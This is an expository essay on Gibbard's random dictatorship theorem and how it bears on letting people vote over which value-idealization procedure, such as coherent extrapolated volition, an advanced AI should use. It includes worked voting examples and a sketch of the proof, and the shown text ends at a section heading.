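# Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem and asking people how an AI should idealize their values

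## What value idealization is and why people might be asked to choose a procedure

Value idealization is the attempt to work out what a person would want under better conditions, for instance if she knew more or had thought for longer, and to act on that rather than on what she asks for today. Some researchers have proposed it as a goal for very advanced AI. An idealization procedure is a specified way of doing this, and there are many. A group that has to settle on one could vote, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that only a very narrow class of voting rules never rewards a false ballot, even when the rules may use chance.

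### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision to ask for box A.

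Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions than the one about the boxes. The AI would do what existing people would largely agree in wanting if they knew more and had considered more. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, Yudkowsky gives three directions for extrapolating a person. The first is knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she could see inside. The second is the consideration of arguments. A man who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is self-knowledge. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing he does it out of goodness of heart, would drop the campaign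 if he could see how much of it came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

The word "coherent" restricts what the AI does with the results. If nearly everyone, so extrapolated, would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, the AI prevents that, but it leaves pizza toppings alone if people would still differ over them. In the 2004 paper, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity can counter a weak and confused preference held by 60%, so the procedure is not a majority vote.

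*Position* (2026) also prefers an idealized target to people's revealed preferences, but it objects that CEV cannot start until someone has solved the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that apply whatever idealized people would want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Anyone who still wants to idealize values has to choose a procedure despite these objections. The second objection makes that choice more pressing, because if the endpoints differ, much depends on which procedure people choose.

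### Why someone has to choose

As Yudkowsky puts it, a person has no display on the back of her neck that shows her volition. An AI would have to run a specific computation that takes in a model of her mind and whatever else the AI knows, and outputs a verdict. A good name for the computation doesn't guarantee that it finds her volition, because someone could give the same name to a process that imagines replacing her with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

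Bad procedures are easy to rule out, but reasonable ones can disagree about the same person. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Suppose we add that Steve really does hurt people. A procedure that only corrects factual errors has nothing to correct in Fred's stated reason, so it returns his wish to kill. A procedure that gives Fred full self-knowledge and follows through on his own wish to be free of hatred returns a different result. Fred sees that he simply hates Steve and that his reason was a rationalization, and he is horrified.

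Yudkowsky prefers the second result, as most readers will. But he calls it a medium-distance extrapolation, meaning that Fred would need extended education and argument before he found it obvious. In a long-distance extrapolation, the present Fred could not understand his own extrapolated volition even if someone explained it. Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at it and too fond of meddling. He holds that different precautions apply to an AI. Someone less sure of that has a respectable reason to prefer the light procedure in general, even though it turns out badly for Steve.

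Yudkowsky's later account describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. To find out what she really wants, one could offer her all three at once and see which she takes, measure which she enjoys most, or predict which she would request after learning that her preferences run in a circle. These methods might pick different toppings, and Yudkowsky allows that the last might give different answers depending on exactly how one explains the circle to her.

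Such differences might disappear if the idealization goes far enough. In 2004 Yudkowsky left open whether different satisfactory starting definitions would lead to different stable endpoints or to much the same one. If several endpoints remained, each best by its own standard, he was content with any of them as long as the result was a good place to live.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic. It considers the view that values are the product of a rational procedure, so that a designer could encode the procedure and the values would follow from it. The designer would still have to specify the procedure, and philosophers who hold such views (it names Korsgaard, Scanlon and Habermas) disagree radically about what the procedure yields. Consulting people's preferences about how to settle such conflicts does not help, because those preferences also conflict, and the regress either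 ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends.

CEV contains a similar loop, since it is supposed to extrapolate people in the way they would wish. Yudkowsky replies that one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum. Some first procedure has to run before anyone can find out which procedure people would want, so somebody has to pick it.

### Asking the people affected

By default, whoever builds the system chooses the idealization procedure. Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he admits that they choose the starting point and that their choice may matter enormously. One way to take the choice away from programmers is to let the people affected vote, using the preferences they have now. A vote is still open to the charge of arbitrariness, because it also has to stop the regress somewhere, but it gives the people who will live with the result a share in deciding where.

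Some also hope that people who disagree about answers can agree about methods. In his later account, Yudkowsky describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, and neither would like a compromise figure, but both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence by agreed rules. He adds that such agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. Voters who can guess what each procedure will produce will judge the procedures partly by their expected results, and they may be tempted to reject a procedure after seeing its actual result.

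Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the company drew up 75 principles from the result. This is a precedent for consulting the public about AI on a fair scale, but not for asking people to choose how their values should be idealized, because participants voted only on rules of conduct, one statement at a time.

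When people rank rival procedures and a rule turns their rankings into a decision, a voter may get a result she prefers by misstating her preferences.

### Nine voters and three procedures

Suppose nine people must choose one of three idealization procedures.

- **A, full information.** The AI works out what each person would value if she knew every relevant fact, including the facts about herself.
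- **B, long group deliberation.** The AI works out what people would value after talking matters through together for a very long time.
- **C, light correction.** The AI corrects plain factual errors, as with Fred and the diamond, and otherwise leaves people's values as they stand.

Their true rankings are these:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
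| 2 | C | B | A |

The two who put C first might distrust any large extrapolation of their values. They would accept deliberation, which at least resembles something humans do, but they like full information least because they cannot tell what sort of being it would produce.

Suppose the group uses plurality voting: each voter's first choice gets one vote, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks any tie. If all nine voters are honest, A wins with 4 votes to 3 for B and 2 for C, which is the worst result for the two voters who rank C first. If one of them puts B at the top of her ballot instead, the count becomes 4 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, and the draw gives A and B an equal chance of winning.

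She gets a lottery, which in Gibbard's sense assigns each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. To tell whether she has gained, we need to compare lotteries, which requires knowing how strongly she prefers one option to another as well as how she ranks them. A utility scale supplies this by giving each option a number. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each option's number by its probability and add up the products.

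Say that C is worth 1 to her, A is worth 0, and B is worth some number b in between. Honesty brings her A for certain, with an expected utility of 0. The false ballot brings her

½ × b + ½ × 0 = b/2,

which is more than 0 whatever b is, as long as she likes B at all better than A. So the false ballot pays on every utility scale that fits her ranking. If the other C-first voter then does the same, B wins outright by 5 votes to 4, and each of them gets b instead of b/2.

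In other cases, the voter's ranking alone doesn't determine whether she should lie. Suppose a false ballot would give her an even chance of C or A, while an honest one would give her B for certain. The gamble is worth ½ to her and B is worth b, so she should lie if b is 0.4 but not if it is 0.8. Under Gibbard's definition, a voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever raise her expected utility by a false report, whatever the others report and for every utility scale that fits her ranking, a test that plurality voting easily fails.

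Five of the nine voters prefer B to A, so the two who lied arguably steered the group towards a better result than honesty would have produced. But a false ballot helps a voter only if she guesses correctly what the others will do. When everyone strategizes and some guess wrongly, the ballots can end up far from what people want, and the winner may not represent their wishes at all (Endriss (2023), lecture slides, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*). In the example, suppose everyone is honest except one A-first voter, who has heard a false rumour that C is ahead and that only B can stop it. She votes for B, and B wins with 4 votes to 3 for A and 2 for C. If she had voted honestly, A would have won.

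Tactical voting is awkward in a vote on idealization because idealization is meant to find what people want underneath their mistaken requests. If people vote tactically when choosing the procedure, the AI starts from a choice that may reflect bad guesses about other people's tactics.

### One procedure for everyone, or one for each person

The nine voters were choosing a single procedure for the AI to apply to all of them. Which procedure each person wants applied to her own values is a different question. If each person's result mattered only to her, no vote would be necessary. Four people would ask for A, three for B and two for C, each would get what she asked for, and nobody could gain by lying.

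But in CEV, everyone's idealized values feed into one decision about a shared future. A voter who ranks C first then has to live with whatever her four neighbours come to want under full information, so she may care which procedure the AI applies to them. She may also choose her own procedure tactically. Since CEV gives more weight to strong and settled preferences than to weak and confused ones, she could ask for the procedure she expects to leave her values strongest, even if she trusts another one more. Letting each person choose for herself therefore removes the strategic problem only to the extent that people's results can be kept separate.

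Yudkowsky makes a related argument against starting from separate individuals. An AI that only carried out each person's extrapolated wish could never revise the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in the rules would be permanent. A collective decision could later hand matters over to individuals, but the reverse would be impossible. His argument is about whose wishes the AI combines and doesn't settle which procedure should produce them, but it does give a reason to expect at least one common choice near the beginning.

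Gibbard's theorem applies most directly to that common choice. It covers rules that use only voters' rankings and are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. Any such rule must pick at random, with fixed probabilities, among simpler rules that each either depend on one voter's ranking or can only choose between two fixed options. No published work appears to apply the theorem to idealization procedures, so applying it here is an inference that needs checking. The question is whether the nine voters, if they insist on a strategyproof rule, must accept something close to picking one of them at random and applying her favourite procedure to everyone.

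## What Gibbard's theorem says and how it is proved

The nine voters could also draw two of the three procedures from a hat and hold a majority vote between them, and nobody could gain by lying under that rule either. They are limited to random dictatorship only if they require a form of efficiency as well. Under random dictatorship, the group draws a voter with fixed probabilities and adopts her first choice. The exact statement of the theorem and the main steps of its proof show why efficiency is needed.

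### The setting

Gibbard considers a community that must adopt exactly one of finitely many options. Each voter hands in a ballot that ranks all the options, with no ties. A decision scheme turns the ballots into a lottery that gives each option a probability of winning. Plurality voting with a random tie-break is a decision scheme, and so is a rule that doesn't use chance, since it gives one option a probability of 1. The ballots contain only rankings, so two voters who rank C first, B second and A third hand in the same ballot, even if one likes B almost as much as C and the other barely prefers B to A.

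Strategyproofness is a demanding condition because it must hold for every profile, meaning every possible combination of ballots, and for every utility scale that fits a voter's ranking. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, define the same condition without mentioning utilities. For every option, an honest ballot must give that option and everything the voter likes better a total probability at least as high as any false ballot would. If a voter ranks C first, B second and A third, her honest ballot must give C at least as much probability as any false ballot would, and the same must hold for C and B combined. Plurality voting fails the second comparison, since her honest ballot gave C and B a combined probability of 0 and her false one gave them ½.

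### The terms of the theorem

Gibbard's theorem is that a decision scheme is strategyproof exactly when it is a probability mixture of simpler schemes, each of which is localized, nonperverse, and either unilateral or duple. In a probability mixture, the group draws one scheme from a fixed list, with probabilities that don't depend on how people vote.

**Unilateral** schemes depend only on one fixed voter's ballot. The obvious example adopts that voter's first choice. A blog post, *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013), mentions another, which picks at random among the voter's top few choices. If she ranks A, B, C and the scheme uses her top two, A and B each win with probability ½.

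**Duple** schemes can only select one of two fixed options. A majority vote between A and B is duple, and it selects A or B even if all nine voters rank C first. Another example from the same post gives each option a probability equal to the share of voters who prefer it to the other, so for the nine voters A gets 4/9 and B gets 5/9.

A unilateral or duple scheme can still reward lying. For example, "adopt voter 1's last choice" is unilateral, but voter 1 gets her favorite option by ranking it last. The theorem excludes this scheme because it isn't **nonperverse**. A scheme is nonperverse if moving an option up a ballot never lowers that option's probability of being chosen.

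A scheme is **localized** if swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot can change the probabilities of those two options only. Suppose a scheme picks whichever of A and B has more first places. This scheme is duple and nonperverse. On the honest ballots A wins by 4 to 3, and the two voters who rank C first have no influence. But if both of them move B above C, B wins by 5 to 4. Swapping B with C has lowered A's probability, so the scheme isn't localized, and these two voters can get B, which they prefer to A, by lying. Counting how many voters rank A above B, wherever the two appear on their ballots, fixes this, and B then wins by 5 to 4 on the honest ballots.

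Gibbard defines localized schemes using sets. A set of options heads a ballot if the voter ranks every member above everything outside the set. In a localized scheme, a voter who changes her ballot can't change the total probability of any set that heads both the old ballot and the new one. This is equivalent to the definition based on swaps, because she can get from one ballot to the other by swapping members with members and non-members with non-members, and no such swap moves probability into or out of the set.

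### Three strategyproof schemes for the nine voters

Gibbard gives three examples of strategyproof schemes and calls them unattractive. They give the nine voters these lotteries:

| Scheme | A (full information) | B (group deliberation) | C (light correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Even coin between the two schemes above | 7/18 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

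Under random ballot, the group draws one of the nine ballots at random and adopts its first choice. This is a mixture of nine unilateral schemes, each with probability 1/9. The C-first voter who gained from lying under plurality voting would now lose by putting B at the top, because that would move a probability of 1/9 from C to B, which she likes less.

Under the random-pair scheme, the group draws two of the three procedures at random and decides between them by majority, using the ballots it has already collected. B beats A by 5 to 4, A beats C by 7 to 2, and B beats C by 7 to 2. Each pair is drawn with probability 1/3, so B wins with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. A false ballot can change the result only if it reverses the voter's true order for the drawn pair, and any such change makes the option she likes less win.

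B would beat either rival in a straight majority vote. Brandt and colleagues proved that no strategyproof scheme can guarantee such an option a probability higher than 2/m, where m is the number of options. The random-pair scheme reaches this limit, which is 2/3 with three options.

Random ballot does better by another standard, which is how many people rank the adopted option first. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) shows that mixtures of dictatorships are the best strategyproof schemes for that aim, and that majority votes on pairs are the best for avoiding options that many people rank last. Seven of the nine voters rank C last and nobody ranks B last. People choosing how an AI should idealize their values might care more about avoiding a procedure they dread than about getting their favourite, which would give them a reason to prefer the random-pair scheme.

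### Why it is enough to look at neighbouring swaps

The proof starts from the lemma that a decision scheme is strategyproof if and only if it is localized and nonperverse. This makes strategyproofness much easier to check, because we can look at one swap at a time instead of comparing every true ranking with every possible lie. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, still use this equivalence for a different problem, assigning houses to people.

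Suppose a scheme is not localized. Then there is a voter with a true ballot and a false ballot that have the same set of options at their head, and the set has a different total probability under each. Say the false ballot raises the total from p to p + e. (If it lowers the total, we exchange the roles of the two ballots and consider a voter whose true ranking is the other one.) Now give each option in the set a utility of at least 1 and less than 1 + e, and every other option a utility of at least 0 and less than e. Honesty is then worth less than

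(1 + e) × p + e × (1 − p) = p + e,

whereas the lie is worth at least 1 × (p + e). So the lie pays. On this scale the voter cares about getting something from the set and hardly at all about which member she gets. A C-first voter under plurality voting is in this position if B is nearly as good as C in her eyes. The set is B and C, p is 0, and e is ½.

Suppose instead that the scheme is localized but perverse. Then some voter who truly ranks x just above y could lower y's probability by reporting y above x. Because the scheme is localized, the probability y loses must go to x. She therefore benefits from misreporting her preference.

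It remains to show that nobody can gain by lying if the scheme has both properties. We can turn a voter's true ballot into any false one by swapping neighbouring options. We move the false ballot's first option up one place at a time until it is at the top, then move its second option up to second place, and so on. To turn C, B, A into A, C, B, for example, the voter moves A past B and then past C. Each swap lifts an option over one that she truly prefers. If the swap changes any probabilities, it moves probability from the better option to the worse one and doesn't affect the other options. No series of these swaps can therefore raise her expected utility on any scale that fits her true ranking.

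### How to take a scheme apart

One direction of the theorem is now easy, because a mixture of localized, nonperverse schemes is itself localized and nonperverse, and therefore strategyproof. The hard direction requires starting with an arbitrary strategyproof scheme and finding its unilateral and duple parts.

The scheme that uses a fair coin to choose between random ballot and random pair is a good test because we already know its parts. Each of the nine voters should have a unilateral part with weight 1/18, and each of the three pairs should have a duple part with weight 1/6.

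Suppose a B-first voter, who ranks B, A, C, moves A above B. If the coin selects random ballot and her ballot is drawn, the group now adopts A instead of B, which adds ½ × 1/9 = 1/18 to A's probability. If the coin selects random pair and the pair is A and B, her switch turns a 5 to 4 win for B into a 5 to 4 win for A, which adds another ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. In total, A's probability rises by 4/18. If a C-first voter moves A above B, A's probability rises by only 1/6, since her first choice is still C. If an A-first voter moves B above A, B's probability rises by only 1/18, since B was already winning the majority vote against A.

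The effect of a swap in this scheme is therefore the sum of one amount that depends only on the voter's own ballot and another that depends only on how everyone ranks the two swapped options against each other. Gibbard proves that this holds for every localized scheme.

Suppose Bob swaps a pair of neighbours other than x and y on his ballot, and Ann then moves y above its neighbour x on hers. If y isn't in Bob's pair, his swap doesn't change y's probability, either before or after Ann's swap, so y gains the same amount from her swap as it would have without his. If y is in his pair, then x is not, and by the same reasoning x loses the same amount as it would have. Since x loses exactly what y gains, Bob's order of x and y is the only part of his ballot that can alter the effect of Ann's swap.

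Next, keep Ann's ballot fixed and compare two different sets of ballots from everyone else. Since it doesn't matter where the others put x and y, we may assume they have both at the bottom. Ann can make her swap by a detour:

1. She moves y down to the bottom.
2. She moves x down until it is just above y.
3. She swaps x and y there.
4. She moves y up to the place it will have on her new ballot.
5. She moves x up until it is just below y.

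We want to know at which steps the change in y's probability could differ between the two sets of ballots. It can't differ at steps 2 and 5, where x passes options other than y and the probability of y doesn't change at all. At steps 1 and 4, y passes various other options. Everyone else ranks those options above y in both sets of ballots, so the effects are the same in both. That leaves step 3. With x and y at the bottom of every ballot, including Ann's, the order of the options above them has no influence on the swap, and its effect depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. Any other part of the effect is the same for both sets of ballots and must come from Ann's ballot alone. Hence

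effect of Ann's swap = (amount fixed by how everyone ranks x against y) + (amount fixed by Ann's own ballot).

Gibbard then extracts **each voter's unilateral component**, which is the probability that the voter is certain to add to each option, whatever the others do. To find Ann's component, he takes each option's probability given her actual ballot and subtracts what it would be if she moved that option to the bottom. Her component gives each option the smallest value of this difference over all possible ballots from the other voters. In the coin-flip scheme, the worst case for Ann is that the majorities are too lopsided for her to swing any of them. She still adds 1/18 to her first choice through the random ballot but adds nothing for certain to the other options, so her component is 1/18 on her first choice.

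A swap changes Ann's component by the smallest amount that it could change the full scheme. Gibbard uses this to prove that the component is itself localized and nonperverse.

An option may have some probability of being chosen even when everyone ranks it last, for instance if the group sometimes picks an option by pure chance. In a localized scheme, this probability is constant. For example, if all nine voters rank C last, reordering A and B above it cannot change C's probability. Gibbard treats these probabilities as a separate part of the scheme, which counts as unilateral because it depends on nobody's ballot. In the coin-flip scheme, they are zero.

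Gibbard then subtracts the constant part and all the voters' components from the original scheme, which leaves a remainder. When Ann swaps x and y on her ballot, the amount fixed by her own ballot cancels out of the change in the remainder, because her component already includes it. The change therefore depends only on how the voters rank x against y. This lets Gibbard define a duple part for every pair of options by moving the two to the bottom of all the ballots and taking the probabilities that the remainder then gives them.

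To check that the duple parts add up to the remainder, he follows a single option x. If every voter ranks x last, it has probability zero in the remainder and in every duple part. He then raises x one place at a time on each ballot until it reaches its actual position. Each time x passes an option w, its probability changes by the same amount in the remainder as in the part for x and w, and stays the same in the parts for other pairs. So x's probability in the remainder still equals the sum of its probabilities in the duple parts when every ballot is back to its actual ranking.

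For nine voters and three options, any strategyproof scheme therefore splits into at most 13 parts: a constant, nine unilateral components and three duples. In the coin-flip scheme, each of the nine voters has weight 1/18 and each of the three pairs has weight 1/6, so the weights add up to 1. Scaling each part up to a weight of 1 turns it into a decision scheme, and the original weights become the probabilities of using each scheme in the mixture.

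### From the theorem to random dictatorship

The random-pair scheme is strategyproof and gives no voter a ballot that decides the outcome alone, so random dictatorships are not the only strategyproof schemes. People sometimes misremember the theorem as proving that they are. *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* is a post correcting an overly narrow version of the theorem that its author had taken from another website.

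Requiring ex post efficiency as well rules out the duples. Ex post efficiency means that an option gets probability zero whenever there is another option that everyone prefers to it. Gibbard's Corollary 1, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, is that with three or more options, a scheme that is both strategyproof and ex post efficient must be a random dictatorship.

Suppose the mixture contains a duple scheme for A and B, and all nine voters put C first. Everyone then prefers C to both A and B, so A and B must have no chance of winning. But the duple scheme always selects one of them, and it has a positive probability in the mixture. So the mixture can't contain a duple scheme for A and B, or for any other pair by the same argument.

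That leaves the unilateral schemes. Consider the one that depends only on Ann's ballot, and suppose she ranks x above y. If everyone else also ranks x above y, efficiency requires y to have probability zero in the mixture and therefore in Ann's part of it. Since Ann's part depends on her ballot alone, y must have probability zero there even when the others disagree with her. The same is true of every option except Ann's first choice, so her part must always select her first choice.

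The argument fails with two options because there is no third option for everyone to prefer. Majority voting between two idealization procedures is both strategyproof and efficient.

The random-pair scheme does nothing inefficient with the nine voters' true rankings, because there is no procedure that all nine rank below another. It fails because it would still draw the pair A and B a third of the time if all nine put C first. Adding a rule that a unanimous first choice always wins would fix this case, but it would give some voters a reason to lie. Suppose eight voters rank C, B, A and the ninth truly ranks A, C, B. If she is honest, there is no unanimous favourite, and the random-pair scheme gives C a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3. If she pretends that C is her favourite, C wins for certain, which she prefers.

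Later versions of the corollary start from weaker or different conditions. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, replace efficiency with unanimity, which requires the group to adopt an option for certain if it is every voter's favourite. Unanimity is enough to exclude the duples. It also forces Ann's part to select her favourite when everyone agrees with her. Since her part depends only on her ballot, it must also select her favourite when others disagree. Duggan (1996) proved a closely related result in *A Geometric Proof of Gibbard's Random Dictatorship Theorem*.

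A group might also hope to avoid random dictatorship by voting for a shortlist of procedures and making the final choice later. Karmokar and colleagues study rules that select shortlists, possibly at random. They assume that voters judge a shortlist by its expected utility, given their beliefs about which option on it will win in the end. If voters may hold any beliefs that give every option some chance, unanimity and strategyproofness again leave only random dictatorships, and the shortlist always contains a single option. If voters treat everything on a shortlist as equally likely to win, the group may also draw two voters and shortlist their favourites. But choosing between those favourites with a fair coin is equivalent to drawing one of the two voters at random. With exactly three options and at least four voters, as in the example here, a somewhat larger class of rules satisfies both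 conditions.

Relaxing efficiency slightly doesn't help much either. Brandt and colleagues let a scheme give a small probability to an option that everyone likes less than some other option. If this probability is never more than (1 − t)/m, where m is the number of options, the scheme must use random dictatorship with probability at least t. With three options, a group that tolerates at most a 1 in 30 chance of such an option must use random dictatorship at least 90% of the time. The coin-flip scheme allows a chance of 1/6 and uses random dictatorship exactly half the time.

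Gibbard's Corollary 2 concerns ex ante efficiency, which requires that no other lottery would give every voter a higher expected utility. With three or more options, this leaves only schemes in which one fixed voter always gets her first choice. Suppose two or more voters have a chance of being drawn, and Ann is one of them. Of three options, Ann's favourite is the worst for everybody else, their favourite is the worst for her, and they all like the third almost as much as their favourites. The draw never selects this compromise, because it is nobody's first choice. Yet everyone would rather have it for certain than face the draw. Gibbard shows that such utilities exist for any set of chances, as long as no single voter's chance is 1.

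### What happens when voters may rank options equally

So far, voters have not been able to express indifference between options, which is unrealistic when the options are idealization procedures. Someone may know that she wants more than light correction but not know whether she prefers full information or group deliberation.

The main theorem fails if ballots may contain ties, and Gibbard's counterexample is serial dictatorship. A fixed dictator gets her first choice. If she has several equal first choices, a second person, whom Gibbard calls the prime henchman, picks among them, and a predetermined list settles any remaining tie. Nobody can gain by lying, but the scheme isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. It can't contain a duple for any pair, because neither option in the pair can win when the dictator's only first choice is a third option. It also can't contain a unilateral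 scheme for anyone except the dictator, because the dictator always gets one of her first choices. The mixture would therefore have to depend only on the dictator's ballot, but the henchman's ballot sometimes matters too.

Gibbard thinks this makes little practical difference. Any strategyproof scheme for ballots that allow ties still coincides with a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes whenever nobody reports a tie. He regards all such mixtures as "grossly defective" ways of making community decisions, so he considers a scheme that matches one on so many profiles defective too. Someone who finds a lottery over people tolerable won't share his judgement of the mixtures. Gibbard also shows that Corollary 2 still holds when ties are allowed, so ex ante efficiency still requires a dictator.

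The natural way to extend random dictatorship to ties is random serial dictatorship. The group puts the voters in a random order, and each voter in turn narrows the options to her favorites among those remaining. Suppose the four A-first voters are in fact indifferent between A and B and prefer both to C. With probability 4/9, one of them comes first and narrows the options to A and B. The first of the other five voters to choose then picks B, since all five prefer it to A. B wins with probability 7/9, C wins with probability 2/9, and A, which nobody strictly prefers to B, never wins.

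Random serial dictatorship remains strategyproof in Gibbard's sense. It is also ex post efficient, even if that condition is extended to options that are worse for some voters and better for none. But it can fail a further test, ordinal efficiency: no other lottery should be at least as good for everyone and better for someone on every utility scale that fits their rankings. This is easier to satisfy than ex ante efficiency in Gibbard's sense, and random dictatorship always satisfies it when there are no ties. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with ties in which random serial dictatorship does not. It has four voters and four options, here labelled K, L, M and N:

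| Voter | Ranking, with equal options joined by "=" |
|---|---|
| 1 | K = M, then L, then N |
| 2 | L = N, then K, then M |
| 3 | K, then N, then L, then M |
| 4 | L, then M, then K, then N |

Random serial dictatorship picks K and L with probability 5/12 each, and M and N with probability 1/12 each. All four voters would do better with an even chance of K or L. Voter 1, for instance, gets one of her two favourites with probability ½ either way, but the even chance of K or L removes the risk of N, which she likes least.

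The same paper proves that no other fair extension of random dictatorship avoids the problem. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, then dropped the assumption that the scheme extends random dictatorship. They proved that with at least four voters and four options, no scheme that treats all voters alike and all options alike is both ordinally efficient and strategyproof. They also used a much weaker form of strategyproofness than Gibbard's, under which a scheme fails only if some lie benefits a voter on every utility scale that fits the voter's ranking. The result therefore doesn't depend on contrived utilities.

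Their proof came from a computer search and uses 47 preference profiles. A separate program that checks formal proofs verified it. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) have since given a proof that uses 13 profiles and takes less than two pages, so a reader can now check the result by hand.

The impossibility doesn't affect a vote on A, B and C, because random serial dictatorship meets all the conditions when there are three options. It would apply if someone added a fourth procedure, which could easily happen because there are many. The group would then have to give up ordinal efficiency, equal treatment or strategyproofness. Ordinal efficiency is probably the easiest to give up, since random serial dictatorship satisfies the other two and is still ex post efficient.

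A group that allows ties has fewer schemes to choose from if it wants every option still in the running to have an equal chance, perhaps because such lotteries are easier to understand. Brandt and Lederer show that with at least three voters and three options, an ex post efficient scheme of this kind can select only favourites of one or two fixed voters, even if it satisfies only the weaker form of strategyproofness. They leave open whether schemes with unequal chances must also select only options that some voter ranks first.

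## The view that truthful reports force a lottery over people

Gibbard's theorem leaves the nine voters with random dictatorship if they want a rule that never rewards lying and never adopts a procedure that everyone likes less than another. One could argue that any group choosing an idealization procedure is in the same position. The argument is an inference from the theorem, and it has four premises:

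1. Voters may rank the procedures in any order, and any combination of rankings may occur.
2. The designers don't know how strongly people care about the differences between procedures.
3. The group must never use a procedure if there is another that everyone prefers to it.
4. No voter may ever gain by handing in a false ballot.

The second premise limits the rule to rankings, so the fourth premise must hold on every utility scale. If there are at least three procedures and one of them must apply to everybody, random dictatorship is the only rule left. If the group also wants to treat all voters alike, each must have an equal chance of being drawn. Lederer (2025) points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that Gibbard's work implies this equal-chance version is the only strategyproof scheme that treats voters equally and always adopts a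 unanimous favourite.

The drawn voter determines only which procedure the AI uses. If she is one of the four who rank A first, the AI works out what all nine people would value under full information and gives her values no extra weight.

The third premise is hard to reject. If the AI used C although every voter preferred A to C, the designers could not justify this to any voter by pointing to her ballot. One objection is that people can agree for incompatible reasons. Ann may prefer A because she expects it to preserve religion, and Bob because he expects it to end religion. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence for A than it seems. But the designers don't know which of them is wrong, and no ballot ranks C above A.

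The word "ever" makes the fourth premise strong. Weaker guarantees exist, but the useful ones require the designers to know something about people's utilities, which the second premise rules out. An AI that can model minds might one day measure how strongly people care, but the vote has to happen before people have agreed on how the AI should read their minds.

### Why any ranking of procedures may occur

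The first premise looks weakest, since people's preferences usually have some structure. Suppose people care only about how far the future departs from the present, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each voter has an ideal point on this scale and prefers outcomes closer to it. This greatly restricts how she can rank outcomes. If the possible outcomes are 20, 50 and 80, for example, nobody can rank 50 last.

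But the voters are ranking procedures, and nobody has told them where each procedure leads, so a voter with any ideal point can hold any ranking of them. The line extends at least 50 units from her ideal point t on one side. For any ordering of the m procedures, she could predict that the first will land 50/m units from t on that side, the second 2 × 50/m units, and so on up to 50. She prefers outcomes closer to t, so she ranks the procedures in that order. One voter's predictions don't constrain another's, so every combination of rankings is possible.

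The same construction supports the second premise. If a voter's utility falls in proportion to distance, we can still give her any utility scale by placing each procedure at a distance proportional to the gap between its utility and her favourite's. If these distances don't fit on the line, we shrink them all by the same factor, which doesn't change how she compares lotteries. So the designers would learn nothing about how strongly people care from knowing that everyone judges outcomes by distance on a line.

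People can even disagree about procedures when they want exactly the same thing. Ann, Bob and Cleo all have an ideal point of 50:

| Voter | Expects A to land at | Expects B to land at | Expects C to land at | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 60 | 70 | A, B, C |
| Bob | 70 | 50 | 60 | B, C, A |
| Cleo | 60 | 70 | 50 | C, A, B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority votes on pairs form a cycle. The voters might well change their rankings if they compared forecasts. The argument rules this out by assuming private values, meaning that nothing other people know would change how a voter ranks the options.

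Even when people agree about where some procedures will land, they may still rank them in any order. This weakens a reply a critic could make, that some forecasts are much more plausible than others because most people would expect light correction to leave things near where they are. Suppose everyone agrees that C will land at 10 and B at 60, and they disagree only about A. A voter with an ideal point of 20 prefers C to B, and she can put A first, second or last by expecting it to land at 25, 40 or 80. A voter with an ideal point of 50 prefers B to C, and she can do the same by expecting A to land at 55, 70 or 95. All six rankings are still possible. With three procedures, people have to agree about where all of them will land before any ranking is ruled out. Some other strategyproof rules then become available, because nobody can rank the middle procedure last.

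The proof shows that every combination of rankings is possible, but it doesn't show that they are all likely. To exclude some combinations, the designers would need to know how people forecast the results of procedures that no one has ever run. Without that knowledge, a rule that is guaranteed never to reward lying has to work for every combination.

### Ballots that contain more than a ranking

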